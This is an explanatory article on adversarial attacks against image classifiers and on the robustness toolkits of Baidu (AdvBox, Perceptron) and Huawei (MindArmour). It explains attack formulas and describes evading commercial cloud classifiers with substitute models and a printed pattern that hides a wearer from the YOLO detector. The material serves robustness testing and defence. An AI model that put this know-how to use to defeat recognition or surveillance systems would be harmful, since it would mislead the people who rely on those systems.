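# Chinese corporate toolkits for adversarial attack and robustness testing: Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent

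## Adversarial examples and the software that tests for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) labels the original correctly but gives a different label after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would not notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the image classifier Inception v3 give any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

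Researchers and companies test models for this weakness with toolkits, which are software libraries that provide attacks, and often defenses and metrics, through one interface. Four large Chinese technology companies have published tools that attack models or the systems around them: Baidu's AdvBox, Huawei's MindArmour, Alibaba's EasyRobust and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Many of the methods in toolkits for image classifiers come from a few papers published from 2014 to 2020, and the toolkits' scores are hard to interpret without knowing those methods.

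### The definition

Write F for the classifier, x for the original input, y for its true label, and ε (epsilon) for the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of distance. The altered image must also remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, add that F must classify x correctly to begin with. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack fixes a label t in advance and succeeds only if F(x′) = t.

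Three distances are in common use. L0 counts the inputs that changed, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest change to any single input. If every pixel in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels changes by 0.1, the L0 distance is 784, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L-infinity distance is 0.1. If instead a single pixel changes from black to white, all three distances are 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change and an L2 budget of 1 allows only the second, so a robustness score cannot be interpreted without knowing the distance and budget used.

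Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of pixel values. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 4/255. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

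### Why small changes add up

In this invented example, changing each pixel by 0.1 changes a classifier's answer. A linear classifier multiplies each of 784 inputs by a weight and adds up the products. It answers "three" if the total is above zero and "seven" if it is below. Every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and a certain image of a three scores 1.0. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.1, assuming no pixel is already at the end of its range. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Together, the 784 changes lower it by 1.568, from 1.0 to −0.568, so the classifier answers "seven". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.056, one twenty-eighth as much.

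*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presents this argument. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, so the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity distance stays the same. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, 192 times as many as in the example. With weights of the same size, a change of about 0.0005 per input would move the score just as far.

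Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, but this explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the region between an image and its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, contrary to the assumption that the network is linear around the image. But Carlini and Wagner tracked the target class's score along the straight line between the two images and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings may be right if neighboring pieces have similar slopes, and the attacks work whether or not the linear explanation is correct.

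### Three attacks that use the gradient

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. During training, a program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker instead adjusts the input to raise the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to determine whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value.

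The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step. It computes the gradient, keeps only the sign for each input, and moves every input by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss and θ stands for the model's parameters. For the linear classifier above, this is exactly the change that the attacker made. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

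One large step is crude when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The symbol Π is the projection. Under an L-infinity budget, it clips any input more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester restarts it several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work showed that the conjecture depends heavily on how PGD is set up.

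FGSM and PGD fix a budget and test whether the model fails within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 form it searches for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change to the input small. The function f in the second term is positive as long as some other class outscores the target, so minimizing it pushes the network toward the target label. Raising κ makes the attack search for inputs that the network misclassifies with higher confidence.

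To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimizes over w. A binary search sets the constant c, because the attack rarely succeeds if c is too small and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimization steps in each. Their attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks.

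### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Square Attack, for instance, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. Other methods estimate the gradient by shifting the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the scores change.

An attacker can also train a substitute model and use full access to it to craft adversarial examples for the target. These often work, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker such transferred attacks are than direct ones. A network that they had trained to resist attack kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD with its own gradients, 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. A test that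 uses only transferred examples can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against an attacker who has stolen the weights.

### Training against attacks and scoring the result

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defense. At each training step, a program attacks the current version of the model, and the model then learns from the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as two nested problems:

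minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation, using FGSM. Training on a mixture of clean and altered digits reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a model can learn to recognize the examples one weak attack produces. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to PGD.

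The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. No one can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. Testers run an attack and count the inputs that survive, which gives an upper bound, since a better attack might break some of the survivors. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how far the bound can move. Model, images and budget are the same in every row below:

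| White-box attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Defending a model against adversarial examples also tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet, the average gap between defended and undefended models of the same architecture was 8.5 points.

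### Gradient masking

A model can withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack doesn't work properly. The most common cause of the second is gradient masking, where adversarial examples are plentiful but the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction for finding them.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, is the standard example. It divides a network's logits by a large constant, typically 100, during training but not in use. This makes the logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner measured their average total size at 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The resulting probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and an attack that follows this gradient makes no progress. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every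 image because it works on the logits, where the gradient is still usable.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness so that any single gradient misled the attacker, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defense broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

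They also listed five symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The list became popular as a test to show that a defense doesn't mask its gradients, which its inventors had not intended. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can mask its gradients without showing the five symptoms.

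### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on the tester's skill. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss function, cross-entropy, which flattens out when the model is very confident. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. They also devised a new loss:

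−(z_y − the largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the effect that protected distillation disappears.

AutoAttack, the resulting package, runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, FAB, which seeks the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One model, for which the developers had reported 31.4%, kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack alone and 0.00% against the second. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum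 test for new defenses and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. They evaluate the models themselves instead of relying on developers' reported results, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They exclude models with zero gradients, random behavior or an internal optimization loop, because no standard test is reliable for those. The benchmark remains in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack its standard tool. CIFAR-10 contains only small images in ten classes, but even the most robust entry under the 8/255 budget in Bunzel's July 2026 count fell from 93.6% accuracy on clean images to 75.28% under AutoAttack. The average entry reached 53.4%.

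### The international libraries

Several similar toolkits already existed outside China when the Chinese ones were released. Croce and colleagues list Baidu's AdvBox alongside the four below.

The first of these libraries was CleverHans, whose technical report first appeared in October 2016. Its contributors came mainly from Google Brain and universities. It provides reference implementations of FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and other attacks, plus adversarial training, for models in the deep learning framework TensorFlow. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, wanted a common standard because a model might score well either because it is robust or because the attack was badly programmed. They ask users to report the library version, the attacks used and every setting.

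*Foolbox*, a tool for comparing models, followed in July 2017. It works with several frameworks, including PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and MXNet, and lets the user choose how to measure distance and what counts as a successful attack.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the broadest of the four. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) covers deep learning frameworks and older methods such as decision trees, and is meant for both researchers and developers of deployed systems. ART's current documentation lists attacks on images, tables, audio and video, including AutoAttack. Besides adversarial examples, ART handles poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model using its answers) and inference (recovering private facts about the training data).

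AdverTorch, from the Canadian laboratory Borealis AI, works only with PyTorch. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes it as a research toolbox with attacks, defenses and training routines.

Such libraries become outdated quickly. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues examined 28 of them in January 2026 for their paper *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026). Only five had received a code change in the previous 180 days, 22 were inactive, and the owner of one had archived it. CleverHans was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. An inactive library will lack newer attacks and may not work with current frameworks.

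### From a test score to a qualified model

A toolkit's results are most conclusive when the model fails. One adversarial example within the perturbation limit proves that the weakness exists, and anyone with the model and the image can check it. Athalye and colleagues point out that the defender has the harder job, because the defender must show that no attack can succeed. A good score shows only that the attacks tested, with the settings used, failed on a given share of the test images.

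Model qualification is a formal decision, based on set tests and thresholds, that a model is fit for a given use. To qualify a classifier that recognizes ships from patrol cameras, for example, a coast guard would first have to decide what an attacker could plausibly do. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 describes an intruder who can edit the digital image, but a crew that paints a pattern on its hull changes a few pixels by a large amount, which exceeds that budget. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Testing against several kinds of change helps, though averages can hide the worst results. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when testing leading CIFAR-10 models under several distance measures.

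The coast guard would also need test images from its own cameras and a check of natural robustness, which is the model's ability to stay accurate under fog, blur, noise and other changes that no attacker designed. It would need a pass mark, which no library can supply because a 75% score might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but useless for identifying a vessel. It would also need a record that lets another laboratory repeat the test. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version, maintenance state, supported frameworks and dependencies. Finally, a body with the authority to refuse the model has to make the decision. A research paper that reports accuracy under PGD documents a measurement, but proof of qualification would look more like an acceptance record, with a named use, a threshold and a responsible office.

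## Baidu's AdvBox

AdvBox is a toolkit for generating adversarial examples against image models. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, released it as open source in 2018. It supports several deep learning frameworks, including Baidu's own, PaddlePaddle. Its developers belong to X-Lab, a group in Baidu's security laboratory that also attacked four commercial image-recognition services, printed a T-shirt that hides its wearer from an object detector, and built a benchmark called Perceptron.

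### From the first release to the last code change

The AdvBox GitHub repository dates from August 8, 2018. The guide to version 0.3, Baidu's *AdvBox*, lists support for PaddlePaddle, Caffe2, Keras and TensorFlow. Version 0.4, released by early December 2018, added PyTorch and MXNet. The guide to that version, Baidu's *AdvBox* (2018), describes the toolkit as widely used within Baidu, but its examples use public models such as AlexNet and ResNet50, and it doesn't name any Baidu products or models tested with the toolkit.

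The paper *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) followed in January 2020. It sets out the design, lists the attacks and defenses, and illustrates several demonstrations. By then the repository had grown into a collection of tools, which Baidu's *Advbox Family* describes. AdversarialBox is the attack library and builds on version 1 of Foolbox. AdvSDK is a lightweight version for PaddlePaddle alone. AdvDetect is meant to find adversarial examples in large amounts of data, and AdvPoison deals with corrupted training data.

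Work on the code has since stopped. PT-Edge's *AdvBox*, an index entry from April 2026, dates the last change to February 15, 2023, and lists 1,412 stars. Ecosyste.ms' *AdvBox*, an entry in another index, counts 351 code changes from 19 accounts, 300 of them from a single account. A program that automatically suggests updates to outdated components submitted 36 of the 63 changes proposed for review. The installation files still require TensorFlow 1.10.1 and Keras 2.2.2, both from 2018, so running AdvBox as written means recreating a software environment from that year.

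Baidu started another security project for PaddlePaddle, called PaddleSleeve. Its repository dates from May 2021 and last changed in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PaddleSleeve*. In its security guidelines, PaddlePaddle recommends PaddleSleeve for testing models against adversarial examples and simulated natural conditions, and for adversarial training. Unlike AdvBox, PaddleSleeve also tests whether an attacker can reconstruct private data from a model or find out whether a given record was in its training set. The guidelines don't mention AdvBox, though, and the two repositories were active at the same time for almost two years. There is no sign of a formal handover, and Baidu most likely built a second toolset for its own framework and let AdvBox lapse.

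### One image from input to acceptance

AdvBox uses three kinds of software object. A model object wraps a neural network and returns its predictions and gradients in the same form regardless of the network's framework. An attack object searches for a change to the image. An adversary object holds the original image, the target label if there is one, and any adversarial example the attack finds. It also checks whether the attack succeeded in causing a misclassification.

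The manual for the attack library, Baidu's *Adversarialbox*, contains an example in which a user attacks ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, through Keras:

1. The user loads the trained network and scales a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. The user creates the model object and specifies which layer holds the logits, that pixel values run from 0 to 255, and what average color to subtract before classification.
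3. The adversary object stores the photograph and the label that the network gives it.
4. The attack, an untargeted FGSM, computes the gradient and shifts the pixels by a step of size 1.
5. The network classifies the altered photograph. If the label has changed, the adversary object accepts the image as an adversarial example. If not, the attack continues, for up to 100 steps.

With these settings the attack can repeat its step many times, whereas FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it takes only one step. Two testers who both report "FGSM" may therefore have run attacks of quite different strength. The example code also rounds the accepted image's decimal values to whole pixel values so that the user can view it. Rounding can undo a small change, so a careful tester would classify the converted image again.

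AdvBox can also run a black-box attack without any programming. The user starts a model behind GraphPipe, software that serves predictions over a network and hides the underlying framework, and then gives AdvBox the address. An algorithm called LocalSearch changes five pixels per round, for up to 200 rounds, using only the model's outputs. The manual's sample run attacks SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, with a photograph of a mug. The label changed from coffee mug to bucket (ImageNet classes 504 and 463) on the fourth try, and the run took 100 seconds.

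In the log of that run, the winning class had a probability of about 0.0015 just before the label changed, barely more than the 0.001 that a uniform guess would give each of 1,000 classes. Either the model was almost completely uncertain, or the software converted scores to probabilities twice. The second explanation fits the numbers well, because a repeated conversion would turn a confidence of 40% into 0.0015. Converting twice would not change the top label, but the logged figures are not a reliable measure of the model's confidence.

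### The attacks and defenses

Goodman and colleagues list six attacks and assign a distance to four of them. For the other two, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, the table gives the usual distance.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | L-infinity, within a budget |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | Several smaller FGSM steps | L-infinity, within a budget |
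| PGD | Small steps, each projected back into the budget | L-infinity, within a budget |
| DeepFool | Steps toward the nearest boundary between classes | L2, minimized |
| Carlini-Wagner | Optimization that weighs size of change against success | L2, minimized |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) | Large changes to the few pixels that matter most | L0, kept small |

For some attacks, AdvBox can also try a range of settings and look for the smallest change that works, which gives an approximate minimum.

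The manual has a different list, whose ten attacks include LocalSearch and one that alters a single pixel, but not PGD, the usual baseline for L-infinity robustness. An independent review titled *AdvBox* found that it takes some effort to locate all the advertised attacks in the code. The reviewer also called the documentation incomplete and noted that the AdvDetect page was empty.

Three of the six defenses in the paper alter the input before the network classifies it. Feature squeezing stores each pixel with fewer bits, spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbors, and thermometer encoding turns a pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values that show which thresholds it passes. The other three change how the network learns. Label smoothing trains it toward slightly less certain answers, Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images,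 and adversarial training has the network learn from attacked images.

Thermometer encoding is a poor choice for a toolkit like AdvBox. Athalye and colleagues broke this defense in 2018, and the developers must have added it after Baidu's December 2018 guide, which doesn't include it. It works largely by masking gradients, so a model protected with it could appear more robust than it is when tested with AdvBox's standard gradient attacks.

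### Perceptron

X-Lab's benchmark, Perceptron, is a separate program with its own repository. The repository dates from May 2019 and, according to Ecosyste.ms' *perceptron-benchmark*, last changed in August 2022. Perceptron tests image classifiers, object detectors (models that find and label objects in a picture) and commercial cloud services. The user picks a framework, a model, a definition of failure, an image and a type of change to make to it, then starts the test with one command. In their documentation, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, the developers say that it improves on CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's toolbox and AdvBox by offering a more consistent interface, standardized measurements and, for some changes, guaranteed bounds.

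In *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia, Hao (2020) explained why the team wanted more than gradient attacks. Hao divided robustness testing into a security part, with attacks such as FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and a safety part, which corresponds to natural robustness and covers scaling, lighting, weather, blur and camera shake. Goodman and colleagues list eight kinds of test in Perceptron. One is Carlini-Wagner, and the other seven belong to the safety part: Gaussian, uniform and pepper noise, Gaussian blur, brightness, rotation and bad weather. The software documentation, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *perceptron.benchmarks*, also lists motion blur and reduced contrast but no weather test.

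Each test searches for the mildest version of a change that makes the model fail, such as the weakest blur that turns "cat" into something else, and records how much the image differs from the original. The default measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the inputs. In a 28-by-28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, while changing one pixel from black to white gives about 0.0013. A higher error means the model withstood a larger change.

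This produces one number per image, whereas robust accuracy is one percentage for a whole test set, so the two cannot be compared directly. Mean squared error also suits some changes better than others. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees shifts every edge and can produce a large error, even though the picture looks almost the same to a person. An angle is easier to interpret for rotation. On Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard*, the developers plot the range of angles over which a model's answer verifiably stays the same. The only other results on that page are for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and a "Coming Soon" notice appears below them.

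### Attacks on commercial image services

Companies that sell image recognition online keep their models on their own servers, so customers see only the answers. X-Lab set out to show that this secrecy offers little protection. The team altered 100 ImageNet photographs of cats, submitted them to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and counted how many received a top label other than "cat".

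Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, first tested changes that take a few lines of code and no knowledge of machine learning. They added Gaussian noise, turned between 1% and 4% of the pixels black or white, rotated the pictures by 45 to 180 degrees, or removed color. With either kind of noise, the Google, Microsoft and Clarifai services misclassified almost every image. Amazon's service still labeled more than half of the altered images correctly, and Goodman and Wei speculate that this is because it cleans up images before classifying them.

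They also blended each cat with a busy background picture:

x′ = α · x + (1 − α) · B,

where B is the background and α is the cat's share of the blend. When the cat made up between 10% and 20% of the image, the attack succeeded nearly every time on all four services. Goodman and Wei point out that a person can still see the cat at 20%. But four fifths of such an image is something else, so it is debatable whether a different top label is even a mistake. None of these pictures is an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the changes are large and obvious.

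As a defense, they suggest filtering out noise and training on rotated and grey images. They couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they tested the idea on their own classifier of four animal classes. Training on the extra images lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.5%.

Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, turned to changes that are harder to see. These require gradients, which the services don't reveal, so Goodman took them from a substitute model. Goodman first sent each photograph to the service and recorded the label, then took ResNet-152, a public network trained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on the recorded labels. Finally, Goodman ran PGD against the substitute and sent the altered photographs to the real service.

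The loss function in the last step is the new part. It is

L = class loss + β · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h is the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to features such as eyes and noses, and β is 0.1. The class loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner, raises the score of a wrong label above that of "cat". The second term pushes the features themselves away from those of the original. Goodman assumed that commercial services build on the same few public networks, so that damage to these features would carry over from one model to another.

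The attack needs two queries per image and succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four services. Goodman cites an earlier method that probes the target repeatedly instead of using a substitute, and it needed 104,342 queries on average to reach a 95.5% success rate. Transfer alone does not explain the attack's success. Hao reports that adversarial examples crafted to fool several public networks at once succeeded less than half the time on Amazon, Google and Clarifai, and attributes this to the services' resizing and cropping of incoming pictures.

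| Share of cat photographs labeled wrongly | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1% | 3% | 42% | 3% |
| Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise | under 50% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Blending with a background | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% |
| Several public networks at once | under 50% | under 50% | not given | under 50% |
| Substitute model with feature loss | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

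The Microsoft column is hard to interpret because the service mislabeled 42 of the 100 cat photographs before any attack. If the attack figures include those photographs, much of the apparent success is ordinary classification error. A test on 100 cat photographs is also weak evidence about other subjects.

Goodman's standard for image quality is lenient too. It relies on the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

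PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error, and accepts anything above 20 decibels. At exactly 20 decibels the typical pixel is off by 25.5 levels out of 255. An attack within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels can never fall below about 30 decibels. The 90% figure may therefore reflect larger changes than academic tests allow, and Goodman reports results by the size of each PGD step, from 1 to 8, instead of by the total budget.

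It is also unclear how much AdvBox contributed to these attacks. Neither of the toolkit's two lists includes the feature-loss method, and Goodman recommends AdvBox only as a quick way to produce examples for adversarial training. The success rates show what the X-Lab team could do, and users of the published toolkit should not expect to match them.

All four services belong to companies other than Baidu and have changed since 2020, but the weakness remains. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports an attack on Baidu's own cloud service using 60 images crafted on Inception v3, without access to Baidu's model. Its method beat several competing transfer attacks by at least five percentage points, both at changing the top label and at the harder task of pushing the correct answer out of the top five.

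### Faces, a T-shirt and deepfakes

The face-recognition demonstration is a white-box attack on FaceNet, a public model that converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two photographs probably show the same person if their embeddings are close together. An attack on an ordinary classifier changes a label's score, but FaceNet doesn't score labels, so the team replaced the usual loss with the distance between embeddings and followed the gradient as before. Goodman and colleagues illustrate the result with three pictures, two of which the model identifies correctly and one incorrectly.

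The "Stealth T-shirt", which X-Lab showed in 2019 at the Chinese edition of the hacker conference Defcon, attacks an object detector through a camera. A detector normally draws a box around each person in view, and the shirt's pattern is supposed to stop it from drawing one around the wearer. The project page credits the method to Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Building Towards Invisible Cloak*, studied physical attacks on the YOLO detector. Most of the team worked at Tsinghua University or the University of Washington, and one was at X-Lab's office in California.

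Unlike a digital pattern, a printed one has to work when the cloth folds, the wearer turns and the light changes. Goodman and colleagues write that their pattern is smaller than those in earlier work and holds up better when the fabric is distorted or creased. They support this with pictures. In one pair, two men stand in front of the camera, and a sheet of paper represents part of the shirt. The detector misses whichever man the paper covers. The demonstration used an open-source version of YOLO, and the team did not show that the shirt would work against a surveillance system with a different detector.

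The deepfake detector is a defensive tool and works differently from the rest of AdvBox. It checks for deepfakes, which are pictures or videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. The repository contains only a short program that sends a file to Baidu's servers, where Baidu's model classifies the face as real or fake. Users can run the detector for free but cannot inspect the model or run white-box attacks on it, and the paper does not report the model's accuracy.

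### The claim to benchmark robustness

The AdvBox paper reports no success rates and no robust accuracy for any model. It doesn't compare the six attacks or measure how much the six defenses help, although Goodman and colleagues write that the toolkit "benchmarks the robustness of machine learning models".

A benchmark usually fixes the models, test images, budget and attack settings and publishes scores that others can check, as RobustBench does. AdvBox provides the tools to run such a test but leaves all of these choices to the user, so two laboratories could use it properly and get different results for the same model. Perceptron came closer to being a benchmark because it standardized the measurements, but its leaderboard only ever covered salt-and-pepper noise and rotation.

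Without reference results, such as published scores on well-known models, users also cannot easily spot programming mistakes in AdvBox's attacks. The safest way to test a model with AdvBox is to run the same attack in a second library and compare the results.

By the time its paper appeared, AdvBox also lacked attacks that researchers wanted. Dong, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company RealAI concluded in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020) that AdvBox, CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's toolbox did not fully support their evaluation, partly because some of the attacks they needed were missing. Neither of AdvBox's lists includes AutoAttack, which became the standard minimum test in 2020, so a model that withstands AdvBox has passed a weaker test than the one used for RobustBench scores.

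## Huawei's MindArmour

MindArmour is the security and privacy library of MindSpore, the deep learning framework that Huawei released as open source in March 2020. It generates adversarial examples, trains models to resist them, searches for failures by altering inputs at random, and checks whether a model leaks its training data. Most of MindArmour works only on models built in MindSpore, whereas AdvBox accepts models from several frameworks. Huawei (2022) named MindArmour as a component of the product it submitted for a formal security evaluation.

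### Growth from 2020 to 2023

Version 0.1 dealt only with adversarial examples. MindSpore's *MindArmour Release Notes* list 13 white-box attacks, seven black-box attacks, five algorithms for detecting adversarial examples, and adversarial training for that version. Later versions added other kinds of test. The notes are undated, but MindArmour's version numbers follow MindSpore's, so the table uses the dates of the MindSpore releases with the same numbers.

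| Version | Framework release | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | March 2020 | Attacks, detectors, adversarial training |
| 0.2 | April 2020 | Fuzz testing guided by neuron coverage |
| 0.3 | May 2020 | Training with differential privacy |
| 0.7 | August 2020 | Membership inference, a test for privacy leaks |
| 1.1 | December 2020 | Attacks on object detectors |
| 1.2 | April 2021 | Model inversion, which reconstructs private data |
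| 1.3 | July 2021 | Drift detection for time series |
| 1.6 | January 2022 | Drift detection for images and fault injection, both as beta versions |
| 1.7 | April 2022 | Natural robustness tests |
| 2.0 | June 2023 | Check that the installed MindSpore version is compatible |

Drift detection checks for changes in the incoming data that could make a model unreliable, such as those caused by a new camera or a different season. Fault injection deliberately introduces errors into the model.

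New features largely stopped after version 1.7. Versions 1.8 and 1.9 added Chinese documentation, and MindSpore's *Release Notes* for 2.0.0 list only the compatibility check and newer versions of three supporting packages. The documentation now calls the library MindSpore Armour, but the code still uses "mindarmour".

MindArmour looks dormant, though Huawei has not withdrawn it. Its release notes list no version after 2.0.0, but the MindSpore website still listed it, as MindSpore Armour, among its tools in May 2026. The MindSpore project released version 2.8 of the framework on January 29, 2026, and merged 1,102 code changes in the first quarter, but its report on that quarter doesn't mention Armour (MindSpore, 2026). The framework's code also moved that January from Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, to its rival AtomGit, and it is unclear whether MindArmour's code moved too.

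### Generation, detection, defense and evaluation

The adversarial robustness module has four parts. The first generates adversarial examples, and MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks* documents 15 white-box attacks for it. Six take a single step along the gradient, as FGSM does. Some of these start with a random shift or step toward the label the model rates least likely. Five are iterative, including PGD and one that randomly transforms the image at each step so that the resulting example works better against other models. The other four are DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA and L-BFGS, an early attack that uses a general-purpose optimizer to search for a small change to the input.

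The default settings are weak for a serious test. PGD takes five steps, where Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 against their CIFAR-10 network. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs five rounds of search with at most 1,000 optimization steps each, one fortieth of the total Carlini and Wagner used when comparing versions of their attack. It also returns the first adversarial example it finds unless the user asks for the smallest. These defaults can show that a model fails, but they give little information about how small a change would suffice.

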